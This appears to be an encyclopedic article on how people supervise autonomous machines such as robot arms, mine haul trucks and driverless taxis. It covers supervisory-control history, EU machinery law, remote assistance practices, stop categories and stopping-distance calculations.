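# Human supervision of autonomous machines and control of access to their working areas

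## Autonomous machines, their supervisors and their working areas

An autonomous machine carries out a physical task, such as welding a car body or hauling ore, without anyone steering it from moment to moment. Most such machines have a supervisor, a person who is responsible for the machine while it works. The supervisor can intervene, for instance by stopping the machine, restarting it or sending it somewhere safe, but does not control its movements. Piloting means controlling the movements continuously, either on board or remotely. Many autonomous machines also have a restricted working area, where the machine may move and people may enter only under set conditions.

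Supervision in this sense grew out of 1960s research on remotely controlled arms. The restricted area is older and descends from the guards that nineteenth-century factory laws required around moving machinery. Engineers now often use both on the same machine, and how much they rely on each depends on where the machine works and who is likely to be near it.

### A robot arm, a haul truck and a taxi

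An industrial robot arm in a car plant picks up a part, welds it, puts it down, and repeats this all shift. The arm is surrounded by a fence whose gate has an interlock, a device that prevents hazardous movement while the gate is open. The supervisor is usually a cell operator, who stands outside at a control panel and may look after several cells at once. From the panel, the operator can start or stop the cycle, clear a fault and restart, or press the emergency stop. Changing what the arm does is normally a technician's job. While the arm runs automatically, nobody is within its reach. Other workers walk past outside the fence, and anyone who has to free a jammed part must stop the arm before going in.

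A driverless haul truck in an open-pit mine carries rock from a shovel to a crusher or a dump. The larger models weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded. They follow mapped roads by satellite positioning and scan for obstacles with radar and lasers. A controller supervises a whole fleet on a map display, sometimes from a control room more than a thousand kilometres from the pit. The controller can send a truck to a different shovel, close a stretch of road, hold a truck, or release one that has stopped for a harmless obstacle. If a truck can't continue on its own, a worker climbs into the cab and drives it. People who enter the trucks' area are mostly in graders, water carts and pickups that broadcast their position. Mines generally keep people on foot out while the trucks are running.

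The driverless taxi carries passengers on public streets, among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who have not agreed to its presence or been trained to deal with it. Its supervisor is also the hardest to identify. *Advice, not control* (2026), by Waymo, the largest American operator, describes remote assistance agents who answer requests for information from the car. The driving software may use the answer or reject it. The agents do not watch any vehicle continuously, so they resemble a help desk more than a mine controller. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. By October the fleet had reached about 4,000 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). A separate Event Response Team deals with crashes and emergency services, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*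 (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped vehicle.

Other companies divide control between remote staff and software differently. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports answers from seven developers of driverless vehicles. Remote staff generally gave guidance or approvals and left steering, braking and acceleration to the software. Tesla's staff, however, could also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, and while doing so they are piloting it, whatever their job title. Several companies also said that their vehicles move to a safe state, typically by pulling over, when they cannot reach a remote assistant in time.

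### How supervisory control began

Since the 1940s, nuclear laboratories had handled radioactive material with pairs of linked mechanical arms. An operator moved one arm by hand, and the other arm, behind the shielding, copied the movement and passed back any resistance it met. Once electrical links replaced steel tapes, the operator could be any distance away, and space engineers began to think about putting such arms on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and the picture of what the arm has done takes as long to return. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell set out to measure how this delay affects the work.

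Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple handling task with a delay between the operator's arm and the remote one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks and found that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to, which he called "move-and-wait". They made a movement, then stopped and waited to see the result before making the next.

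A little control theory shows why they had to. Suppose an operator tries to steer continuously, shrinking whatever error appears on the screen at a rate proportional to its size. With no delay, the error dies away smoothly however hard the operator corrects. With a loop delay of *T* seconds, the operator is correcting the error of *T* seconds ago, and the error *e* follows

de/dt = −k · e(t − T),

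where *k* measures how strongly the operator corrects. The error shrinks smoothly only while *kT* stays below about 0.37. Above that the arm overshoots and swings back, and above about 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. With the Moon's loop delay of 2.6 seconds, an operator who wants no overshoot can take out only about 14 per cent of the visible error per second. A person steering through a delay can therefore be quick and unstable, or stable and slow.

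When signals are delayed, feeding forces back to the operator's hand makes control even harder. The push from an obstacle arrives late and moves the hand, which sends a new command to the machine, and the control loop becomes unstable. Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that both theory and experiment had shown that continuous force feedback fails under delay for this reason.

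Move-and-wait avoids the instability, because the operator never corrects while old information is still on its way. However, each movement adds a wait of one full delay, so a job takes roughly as long as it would without delay, plus the number of waits multiplied by *T*. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, thought this might be tolerable on the Moon but certainly not on Mars, for which they gave a minimum loop delay of 188 seconds. That figure is close to the one-way travel time at the planet's nearest approach; the full loop takes a little over six minutes. A job of twenty movements would involve about 52 seconds of waiting on the Moon and two hours on Mars.

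Engineers cannot shorten the delay set by the speed of light, but they can reduce the number of waits by letting the operator order more of the job at a time. If the remote arm can carry out "pick up that block" on its own, a task of twenty movements may need only four orders, and the waiting time for a task on Mars may fall from two hours to about 25 minutes. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed this approach, with a computer at the remote site to read the arm's sensors and correct its movements without transmission delay. Fast corrections, which delay would make unstable, were therefore handled on site. Only goals, adjustments and reports travelled between the operator and the remote site, and delays in these messages do not make the arm unstable.

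Their design had three loops. The remote loop ran between the arm and its own computer, and worked toward one short-range goal at a time. The supervisory loop ran through the operator, who occasionally set goals, adjusted the machine's settings and, if necessary, guided the arm directly. The local loop ran between the operator and a nearby computer that held a model of the remote arm, so the operator could try out an order and see its probable result at once. The MIT group also developed a programming language for the orders. Its basic instruction was to move in some direction until a sensor detected contact or the arm had gone a set distance. From these instructions a programmer could build commands like those given to a very small child, such as "get this object" and "put it on that one".

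For this to work, the operator had to choose subgoals close enough to the present situation for the machine to reach them on its own. A machine with poor sensors or a weak program needed subgoals so small that setting them was little better than moving the arm directly. Ferrell and Sheridan also expected that when something went wrong in a complex system, the person and the machine would need to exchange a lot of information to fix it. The delay would again slow the work while they did so.

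The idea soon proved useful on Earth. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so an undersea vehicle controlled by sound from 1.5 kilometres away has a loop delay of two seconds, not much shorter than the delay to the Moon. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control the arms and sensors of such vehicles at different degrees of automation, and introduced a much-cited scale of automation levels. Sheridan also pointed out that the scheme helps even without a delay, because a gripper about to drop or hit something must react faster than a distant person can. Cheng and Zelinsky (2001), in *Supervised Autonomy*, later applied the scheme to a mobile robot that handled basic perception and movement itself and took simple navigation instructions from its user. By then the term had spread well beyond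 remote arms. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, extends it to aircraft with autopilots and to factory automation.

Driverless taxis show the same division of labour at much shorter delays. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about four metres in that time. But an answer about whether the road ahead is closed can usually arrive half a second late without harm, if the car can wait for it.

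### What a supervisor does

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the word "supervisory" to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. The report also describes Sheridan's account of the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions.

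Planning means deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. A mine controller plans by working out which trucks will serve which shovel on the next shift. The next step is teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, and it means putting the plan into a form the machine can execute. The technician at the robot cell teaches the arm a weld by leading it through the positions with a handheld control box, called a teach pendant, and storing each one.

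Monitoring takes up most of a quiet shift. The supervisor checks that the automatic operation is satisfactory and makes small adjustments, as when a mine controller sees trucks queuing at the crusher and spaces them out. How much people watch the machine depends partly on how far they trust it. In one of the MIT simulations that Ferrell and Sheridan describe, the display went dark during automatic operations unless the operator asked for it. Operators who had met faults in the automatic routines kept asking for it to make sure that the system was still working.

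Intervening means interrupting automatic operation to end one task and begin another, or to deal with an emergency. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is a lift attendant who sees a passenger hurrying towards the closing doors and presses the button to reopen them. A cell operator who stops the arm because a part has slipped in its gripper is also intervening. Finally, learning means using experience to plan better. If taxis repeatedly need help at one set of roadworks, the operating company can route the fleet around the site.

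These five functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjustment repeat continually, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a somewhat longer interval, and what people learn may not change the plans for weeks. Sheridan's later retrospective for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six functions, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis is a separate step because a supervisor may see at once that a truck has stopped but need several minutes to find out why.

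### Intervention and boundaries as protection

Supervisors are responsible for production as well as safety, and much of a mine controller's daily work concerns production. Three terms help to distinguish what a supervisor can contribute to people's safety from what a fence can. A hazard is something that can cause injury, such as a swinging arm or a moving truck. Exposure is the presence of people where the hazard can reach them, and it increases with how often they are there and for how long. Risk combines the likelihood of an injury with its severity. A 400-tonne truck driving all night around an empty pit is a serious hazard, but it poses no risk of injury because nobody is exposed to it.

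A boundary protects people by reducing their exposure to the machine. A robot arm inside a fence is as fast and heavy as it was before, but nobody is within its reach. A major advantage is that this protection does not depend on anyone paying attention at the critical moment. However, it lasts only as long as people stay outside, and some have good reasons to go in, such as maintaining the arm, clearing jammed parts or grading haul roads.

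A supervisor can intervene to reduce the likelihood of harm, and sometimes its severity, after a dangerous situation has begun to develop. Unlike a fence, a supervisor can respond to events that no designer foresaw. But this protection depends on a series of steps that each take time. Signs of trouble have to reach the supervisor, who has to notice them, understand them and choose an order. The order then has to reach the machine, which has to be able to carry it out. A truck at 40 kilometres per hour covers 11 metres every second, so if a controller takes three seconds to react, the truck travels 33 metres before the brakes begin to act. For dangers that develop faster than a supervisor can respond, designers rely on the machine's own safety functions, such as a protective stop that a sensor triggers.

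The robot cell relies almost entirely on its boundary for protection, and its operator is there mainly to keep production going. In the mine, supervision and access control overlap, because the controller who can halt a truck may also decide whether a grader is allowed onto the truck's road. The taxi has no boundary, so its safety functions have to respond to anyone who steps into the street. A remote assistant can help only when there is enough time to ask for it.

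## Supervising a machine without piloting it

The European Union's 2006 directive on machine safety assumes that every machine has a driver or operator responsible for its movement, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021). A haul truck that steers itself has no such person. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation adds the role of supervisor and limits what a supervisor may order a machine to do.

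### The supervisor in European law

Both a driver and a supervisor can work at a distance from the machine. Under the regulation, a driver is responsible for a machine's movement and may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control, so someone who steers a demolition robot with a joystick from the next room is its driver. A supervisor is responsible for "autonomous mobile machinery", which can run in a mode where all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement.

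The regulation defines the "supervisory function" as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. The supervisor can order the machine to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and a safe state, but cannot steer it around an obstacle.

The device must allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. It must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alert them when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

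The regulation requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. Suppose a driverless forklift stops in a warehouse aisle because its laser scanner has detected an obstacle. The supervisor, in an office across the yard, receives an alert and opens the camera view. A sheet of packing film set off the scanner and has since blown clear, so the supervisor orders a restart. If the scanner has developed a fault in the meantime, the control system must block the order, and someone will have to walk over to the forklift. If the restart goes through and a worker then steps into the aisle, the forklift must stop without an order from the supervisor.

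Some of this wording is hard to apply literally. Surveillance need not be permanent, but the machine may run only while the supervisory function is active. These rules are compatible if "active" refers to the equipment, so that the link and alerts must always work but the supervisor may look away. The visibility condition is harder to apply because it covers all three orders, including the order to stop. Read strictly, it would prevent the supervisor from stopping the machine if the camera broke. Designers can avoid this by treating loss of the picture as loss of the whole supervisory function, so that the machine stops without an order.

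It is also unclear whether the limit covers ordinary work instructions. A mine controller who sends a truck to a different shovel is not stopping it, starting it or moving it to safety. Most likely, the limit applies only to the supervisory function, and dispatch instructions can reach the truck through other software. If so, a manufacturer that puts both functions on one screen would have to keep them separate.

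These rules apply only to mobile machinery, which excludes a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, and they require a supervisory function only "where relevant". The regulation also excludes motor vehicles that come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, as driverless taxis generally do. An autonomous haul truck would normally have to comply.

### The 2026 amendment and the missing guidance

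*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, adopted in July 2026, changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Machine makers will meet the requirements for high-risk AI mainly through the Machinery Regulation. In principle, this spares them a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Commission must write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment confirms that the Machinery Regulation's start date did not change.

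Official guidance on supervisors is still missing. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an overview by a firm that sells compliance software, tracks progress on the Commission's official guide. By 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. Its editorial group was still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines. The official guide will help readers interpret the Regulation but will not be legally binding.

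The technical standards that manufacturers normally use to show compliance also need work. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a note by CECE, the European association of construction-equipment makers, describes a review of existing standards for gaps in areas including autonomous behaviour. Where the reviewers find a gap, the EU will still cite the standard, but with restrictions. The first manufacturers to sell supervised machines under the new rules may therefore have to settle some of these questions of wording themselves.

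### From steering to stopping

Outside European machinery law, remote staff do much more than stop and start machines. The seven developers' letters to Senator Markey, including one from the truck company Aurora (2026), describe what these staff can do. The table orders the main kinds of intervention roughly by how much they leave to the machine. Its last column gives the nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation.

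| Intervention | What the person supplies | What the machine works out | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Speed and direction from moment to moment | Little or nothing | Below level 1 |
| Setting a waypoint | The next place to go | The path, the speed and the response to obstacles | 1 |
| Choosing among options | One option from a list | The list, and how to carry out the choice | 2 to 4 |
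| Answering a factual question | A fact, such as whether a lane is closed | What to do about it | None |
| Approving or vetoing | Yes or no to a plan | The plan and its execution | 5 or 6 |
| Stopping | An end to the movement | Everything until the order arrives | 7 to 10 |

Sheridan and Verplank ordered their levels by who finds the options, who chooses one, and what the person learns about it. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision and hands it to the computer to carry out. The computer lists options at level 2 and recommends one at level 3. At level 4 it selects an action, which the person may ignore. At level 5 it carries out its selection if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person in time to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports if asked, and at level 9 it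 reports only if it decides the person should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

The step from level 5 to level 6 makes a large practical difference to a busy supervisor. Suppose a machine proposes a plan while its supervisor is dealing with another machine and does not reply. At level 5 the machine waits and production is lost, whereas at level 6 it carries out the plan without any human check. The supervisor will still be recorded as having had an opportunity to object.

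The letters contain examples from most rows of the table. Tesla's staff can change a car's destination or waypoints. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls stops and sends its remote agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest a different path, such as two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents suggest driving choices or approve those the car proposes when these may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's agents sometimes only check whether a car is occupied or clean.

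The mix of interventions can change quickly as the software improves. At Motional, help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent by March 2026, after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. These shares do not show whether the cars needed help less often overall.

Some interventions do not fit the ten levels well. The scale has no level for a machine that gets a fact from a person and then makes the decision itself, or for one that rejects a person's advice. The amount of information a person supplies is also a poor guide to its influence. For example, if a car's software checks with an agent whether the road ahead is closed, the one-word answer "no" may send the car down that road.

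### Remote assistance and remote driving

The road-vehicle industry's terms for these activities are defined in SAE International's standard J3016. They refer to the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, braking, accelerating and responding to other road users from moment to moment. Remote driving means performing some or all of this task in real time from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle alone, but the vehicle's own system keeps performing the driving task. Suggesting a new path around roadworks counts as assistance if the vehicle then drives the path itself.

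A 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an SAE-affiliated industry group, adds that only the driving system determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Aurora led the work on those definitions. In 2025, Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme, partly to establish whether its agents were assisting or driving. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that its practices followed the consortium's document. Both the definitions and the document came from the industry they describe, so the audit is better evidence that Waymo follows them than that they distinguish assisting from driving correctly.

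### Waymo's request-and-answer design

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes how remote assistance requests work. The car's software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as traffic cones that may or may not close the lane ahead. It can do this as an additional check even when its confidence is high enough to proceed. Waymo's system then passes the request to an available agent whom the company has trained and certified for that type of question.

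While the agent looks at the scene, the software keeps driving and using new sensor data. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers, perhaps because the car has come close enough for its sensors to detect that the cones are on the verge. Otherwise the answer arrives after a few seconds on average, including transmission and the agent's time to review and respond.

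The software then compares the answer with current conditions and may follow it, wait before following it, or reject it. Waymo cites a video in which an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. After an exchange, the agent returns to a common pool and may next receive a request from a different car.

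A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so if a remote assistant takes that long to answer, the car may already have passed the scene the answer describes. Waymo therefore does not use remote assistance to avoid collisions. It also tests in every software release cycle that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions.

A Waymo agent would not be a supervisor under the Machinery Regulation, even if the regulation covered taxis. A supervisor must have a complete view of the machine's operation and can order it to stop, while the agent handles one question at a time and offers advice. Suggesting a path also goes beyond the three limited orders a supervisor may give. If communication fails, a Waymo car can continue driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but a machine under the regulation must not operate without its supervisory function.

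Zoox, another taxi developer, is somewhat closer to the European model. Its remote staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

### Cases near the boundary

Whether a remote person is supervising a machine or piloting it can be judged by what the machine would do if that person sent nothing further. A supervised machine would carry out its last order, or reach a safe state, on its own. A piloted machine would have to stop because nobody was guiding it. The European Union requires this of remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Automatic braking does not settle the question, because many ordinary cars brake for pedestrians by themselves while a person is driving.

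Tesla's direct control is also piloting by this standard, even though it is limited to 10 miles per hour and has other safeguards. According to Tesla's letter, remote operators may use it only as a last resort, to move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee. They can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less or, according to another passage in the letter, only when the car is stationary. The system also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

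Waymo's tool for stranded cars is harder to classify. When a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to the senator in February 2026, and it maintains that it has no remote drivers.

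A single prompt resembles the European order to move to a safe position, since the car makes a short movement that the agent does not correct along the way. However, an agent might need several prompts at different angles and check the video after each one. Such a series would follow Ferrell's move-and-wait strategy and amount to slow piloting. The classification also depends on whether the car's software can refuse or cut short the movement, which Waymo does not specify for this tool.

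The low speeds limit how far a car travels before a remote agent's order reaches it. At 2 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.9 metres per second. Waymo's median latency is 150 milliseconds in each direction, so the car would move roughly 27 centimetres between an event and the arrival of an order, even if the agent reacted instantly. At 10 miles per hour it would move 1.3 metres, and a real person's reaction time would add several metres more.

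Tesla's staff can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. Because Tesla lists this as a discrete command, it is closer to Waymo's prompt than to Tesla's own direct control. The same employee may assist a car with one command and pilot it a minute later, so it makes more sense to classify each intervention than the job.

Setting waypoints gradually becomes steering as the waypoints get closer together. Suppose a car is moving at 10 kilometres per hour, or 2.8 metres per second. If an agent sets waypoints 50 metres apart, the car has about 18 seconds between them in which to choose its line, adjust its speed and give way to others. If the waypoints are one metre apart, the car passes one every 0.36 seconds. The agent has then set nearly the whole path, and the software only connects the points. Very small subgoals had the same drawback for Ferrell and Sheridan's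 remote arms.

No particular spacing between path points separates assistance from piloting. An agent who draws a detailed path while the car is stationary is not necessarily piloting it, provided that the car can leave the path, wait or refuse when conditions change, but an agent who watches the video and keeps adding points just ahead of the moving car is piloting it.

### Who has the last word

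The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven developers said their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The main reason is that the vehicle has more recent information. A remote agent may approve a turn just before a cyclist enters the junction, and the car's sensors will detect the cyclist before the agent does. Zoox makes this argument about stale video. Letting the vehicle reject advice also gives some protection against agents' mistakes, such as selecting the wrong lane, and against people who break into the system. Aurora says its trucks accept no remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder could not drive them.

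There are also good reasons to give the human the final decision. A vehicle often requests help because its software cannot reliably identify something its sensors detect, and the same software then has to assess whether the human's answer is safe. If it mistakes a cloud of steam for a solid obstacle, the vehicle may reject every suggestion to drive through and keep blocking the street. It is also hard to hold supervisors responsible for a machine that can disregard their instructions.

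The software's check is less useful if it tends to fail in the same situations as the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that agents give unsafe advice once in 1,000 answers and that the software catches 90 per cent of these errors. The car would then follow unsafe advice once in 10,000 answers. If the software catches only 30 per cent, because requests come mainly from scenes that it interprets poorly, the rate rises to seven in 10,000. In a real incident, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

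The conflict is smaller if stopping and moving follow different rules. A machine can be built so that either the person or the software can stop it, but it moves only if both permit it. A mistake by either one then usually causes a delay rather than an injury. This arrangement fails when standing still is dangerous, for instance when a car has stopped on a railway crossing and its software will not move it forward. Someone must then be able to overrule the software, either remotely or from the driver's seat. Tesla's direct control only partly provides this, because the driving system must first grant the operator access.

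A related dispute is over who may switch a machine between autonomous operation and piloting. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, compared two arrangements for a robot that an operator could either drive with a joypad or send to a point on a map. In one, only the operator could change modes; in the other, software that tracked the robot's performance could change them too. The shared arrangement improved navigation and reduced the operators' workload in a simulation, but in a more realistic experiment with a physical robot, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. Sharing authority can therefore cause conflict unless the designer specifies whether the operator or the software prevails when they disagree.

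The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself. A supervisor's order to start therefore cannot cancel a protective stop while someone is standing in front of the machine. The rule does not let the machine override its supervisor's orders in general, and it gives no basis for ignoring an order to stop or reduce movement.

The requirements due by August 2028 may complicate this division. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, under which human overseers must be able, where appropriate, to override a system's output as well as interrupt it. If a truck's pedestrian detector is a high-risk AI system, the Commission will have to reconcile the supervisor's power to override the detector with the rule that the truck performs its safety functions by itself.

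## Stopping the machine and reaching a safe state

An autonomous machine may stop because its supervisor orders it to, a sensor detects someone in its path, a worker beside it presses a red stop button, or it loses contact with its supervisor. These stops differ in how they affect the machine's power and in what people must do before it moves again.

### Ordinary, protective and emergency stops

An ordinary stop ends work for routine reasons, such as a tool change or the end of a shift. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the stop control must take priority over the start control and bring the machine safely to a complete standstill. The machine must then cut the energy to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. If production requires the power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill.

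A protective stop is automatic, so it works whether or not a supervisor is watching. In the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes the usual wiring, in which a presence-sensing device signals a dedicated safety input. One common device is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across an opening, which stops the robot when someone breaks a beam.

One person's manual action triggers an emergency stop, according to *Stop and emergency stop function*, a guide by the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen. The regulation requires the stop to work in every operating mode and to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It must supplement other protective measures, not replace them, because it protects people only if someone sees the danger and can reach the button. A manufacturer may leave it out if it would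 not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

A supervisor's remote stop button is pressed by a person, like an emergency stop, but its signal has to cross a wireless network. *New EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide by the industrial communication equipment maker HMS Networks, recommends safety protocols such as PROFIsafe, which number the messages and check them for errors. It also advises keeping the remote stop and pedestrian detection on separate circuits. The remote stop can run on a slow circuit with cycle times of up to several hundred milliseconds, while pedestrian detection needs a fast one on the vehicle itself.

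### What happens to the power

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. In category 1, the machine brakes under control and loses power once it has stopped. In category 2, it also brakes under control but keeps its power afterwards.

Category 0 suits machines that stop quickly without power, such as a light conveyor or an arm whose brakes spring shut when the current fails. It works even if the control software has crashed. It is a poor choice for heavy parts that coast. A large saw blade might take 30 seconds to run down by itself but only three if its motor brakes it, so category 1 would be safer. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* describes how an electric drive performs a category 1 stop, slowing the motor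 along a set ramp before disconnecting it. The drive has to keep working while the motor slows, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power whether or not the motor has stopped.

Category 2 suits pauses in production because an arm waiting for its next part can hold its position and resume at once. But a control fault could still move the arm while the power is on, so an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, as Control Design notes. A protective stop can be category 2 if a separate safety function monitors the standstill and cuts the power if the arm moves.

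Cutting the power may not make a mobile machine safe, because a loaded truck on a slope can roll with its engine off. The Machinery Regulation exempts the travelling function of mobile machines from its general rules on stop controls. Instead, it requires these machines to slow down, stop and remain stationary safely at every load, speed and gradient the manufacturer designed them for.

### Why a stopped machine must not restart by itself

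People often approach a stopped machine to deal with whatever caused the stop. Suppose a worker walks through a light curtain to free a jammed part. The robot stops when the worker breaks the beams, but two steps later the beams are clear again and the worker is standing next to the arm. If the robot restarted as soon as the beams were clear, the arm would move with the worker inside the cell.

The safety system holds the stop until someone deliberately resets it, preferably from a place where they can see the whole cell. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency-stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The machine must also not start unexpectedly when its power supply or communication link returns.

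The regulation makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart after a stop without human intervention if this creates no hazardous situation. Driverless taxis similarly wait for a pedestrian to cross and then drive on. An automatic restart is defensible if the sensors can still detect a person wherever they are standing. A taxi's sensors scan the road it is about to enter, but a light curtain covers only the entrance to the cell and cannot detect someone already inside.

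### When the link fails

A machine cannot receive a stop order if its communication link fails, so designers make it stop when an expected signal does not arrive. The supervisor's computer sends a short validation message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each valid message resets a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine begins to stop.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes such a system for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. Each of the robot's replies contains a number, and the next message must return that number with every binary digit flipped. A frozen program cannot do this, and a wrong answer does not reset the timer. The exchange confirms that a program is responding, but the program will keep responding even if the supervisor has left the room.

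The time limit is a compromise between stopping quickly and avoiding unnecessary stops. Suppose a haul truck expects ten messages a second and one in a hundred is lost at random. If the truck stopped after two missing messages in a row, it would stop unnecessarily three or four times an hour. If it stopped after three, it would do so about once every 28 hours, which is about once every half hour across a fleet of 50 trucks. If it stopped after four, each truck would stop unnecessarily about once every four months. Each extra message adds a tenth of a second to the delay, during which a truck at 40 kilometres per hour travels 1.1 metres. In a real mine, false stops would be more frequent than calculated here because messages are often lost in bursts, for example when a truck passes behind a rock face. HMS Networks warns that unstable wireless connections can cause significant downtime.

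Operators may be tempted to choose a very long limit. Spot's main heartbeat service accepts limits of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours), and since software version 3.3 the robot can run without it.

Stopping at once is not always the best response to a lost link, because a robot that stops in a radio dead spot stays out of contact until someone fetches it. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets users set a series of responses instead. In the company's example, Spot records the loss after 10 seconds and starts an automatic return after 15. It then has ten seconds to walk back into radio range before it shuts off its motors at 25 seconds, and it turns itself off at 60.

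On roads, the equivalent aim is a minimal risk condition, a state in which the remaining risk is limited and acceptable. The standard example is a car that has pulled over, which Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) also use in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. A taxi that has only lost its link can usually still pull over. If its sensors or driving software fail too, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the least risky state it can reach.

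### Is a machine safe because someone can stop it?

Operators often reassure the public that a person can always stop the machine. For this to make the machine safe, five things have to be true whenever danger arises:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. That person gives the order in time.
3. The order reaches the machine.
4. The machine obeys it.
5. The machine is harmless once it has stopped.

If each of the five conditions were true in 95 per cent of dangerous situations, independently of the others, all five would be true in only about 77 per cent. In practice, several may fail together, for example when a power cut disables the camera picture, the alerts and the radio at once.

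Supervisors can miss a danger because they rely largely on alerts from the machine. If its software misclassifies a crouching worker as a shadow, the machine will neither brake nor send an alert. Engineers can add a second detector that works differently and has its own connection to the brakes, such as a laser scanner that stops the machine for any object, however the software classifies it. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have devices that detect people and obstacles, to work inside a protected enclosure, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

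Even a supervisor who notices the danger may be too late. A machine moving at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* after a delay *t* needs a distance

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

to stop. A haul truck at 40 kilometres per hour moves at 11.1 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, braking alone takes about 31 metres. Suppose 4.5 seconds pass while the picture reaches the supervisor, the supervisor reacts and the order travels back. The truck covers 50 metres in that time and needs about 81 metres in all. An on-board system that reacts in half a second needs about 36 metres.

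The table compares the two for a stationary obstacle that appears at different distances ahead.

| Distance to obstacle | On-board reaction, 0.5 s | Remote order, 4.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Stops with 64 m to spare | Stops with 19 m to spare |
| 70 m | Stops with 34 m to spare | Hits it at about 24 km/h |
| 50 m | Stops with 14 m to spare | Hits it at 40 km/h |
| 20 m | Hits it at about 29 km/h | Hits it at 40 km/h |

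If the obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the supervisor's order takes effect just as the truck reaches it. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the supervisor is looking at the right truck when the obstacle appears. Measured human reaction times vary widely, and some are much longer than the calculation assumes.

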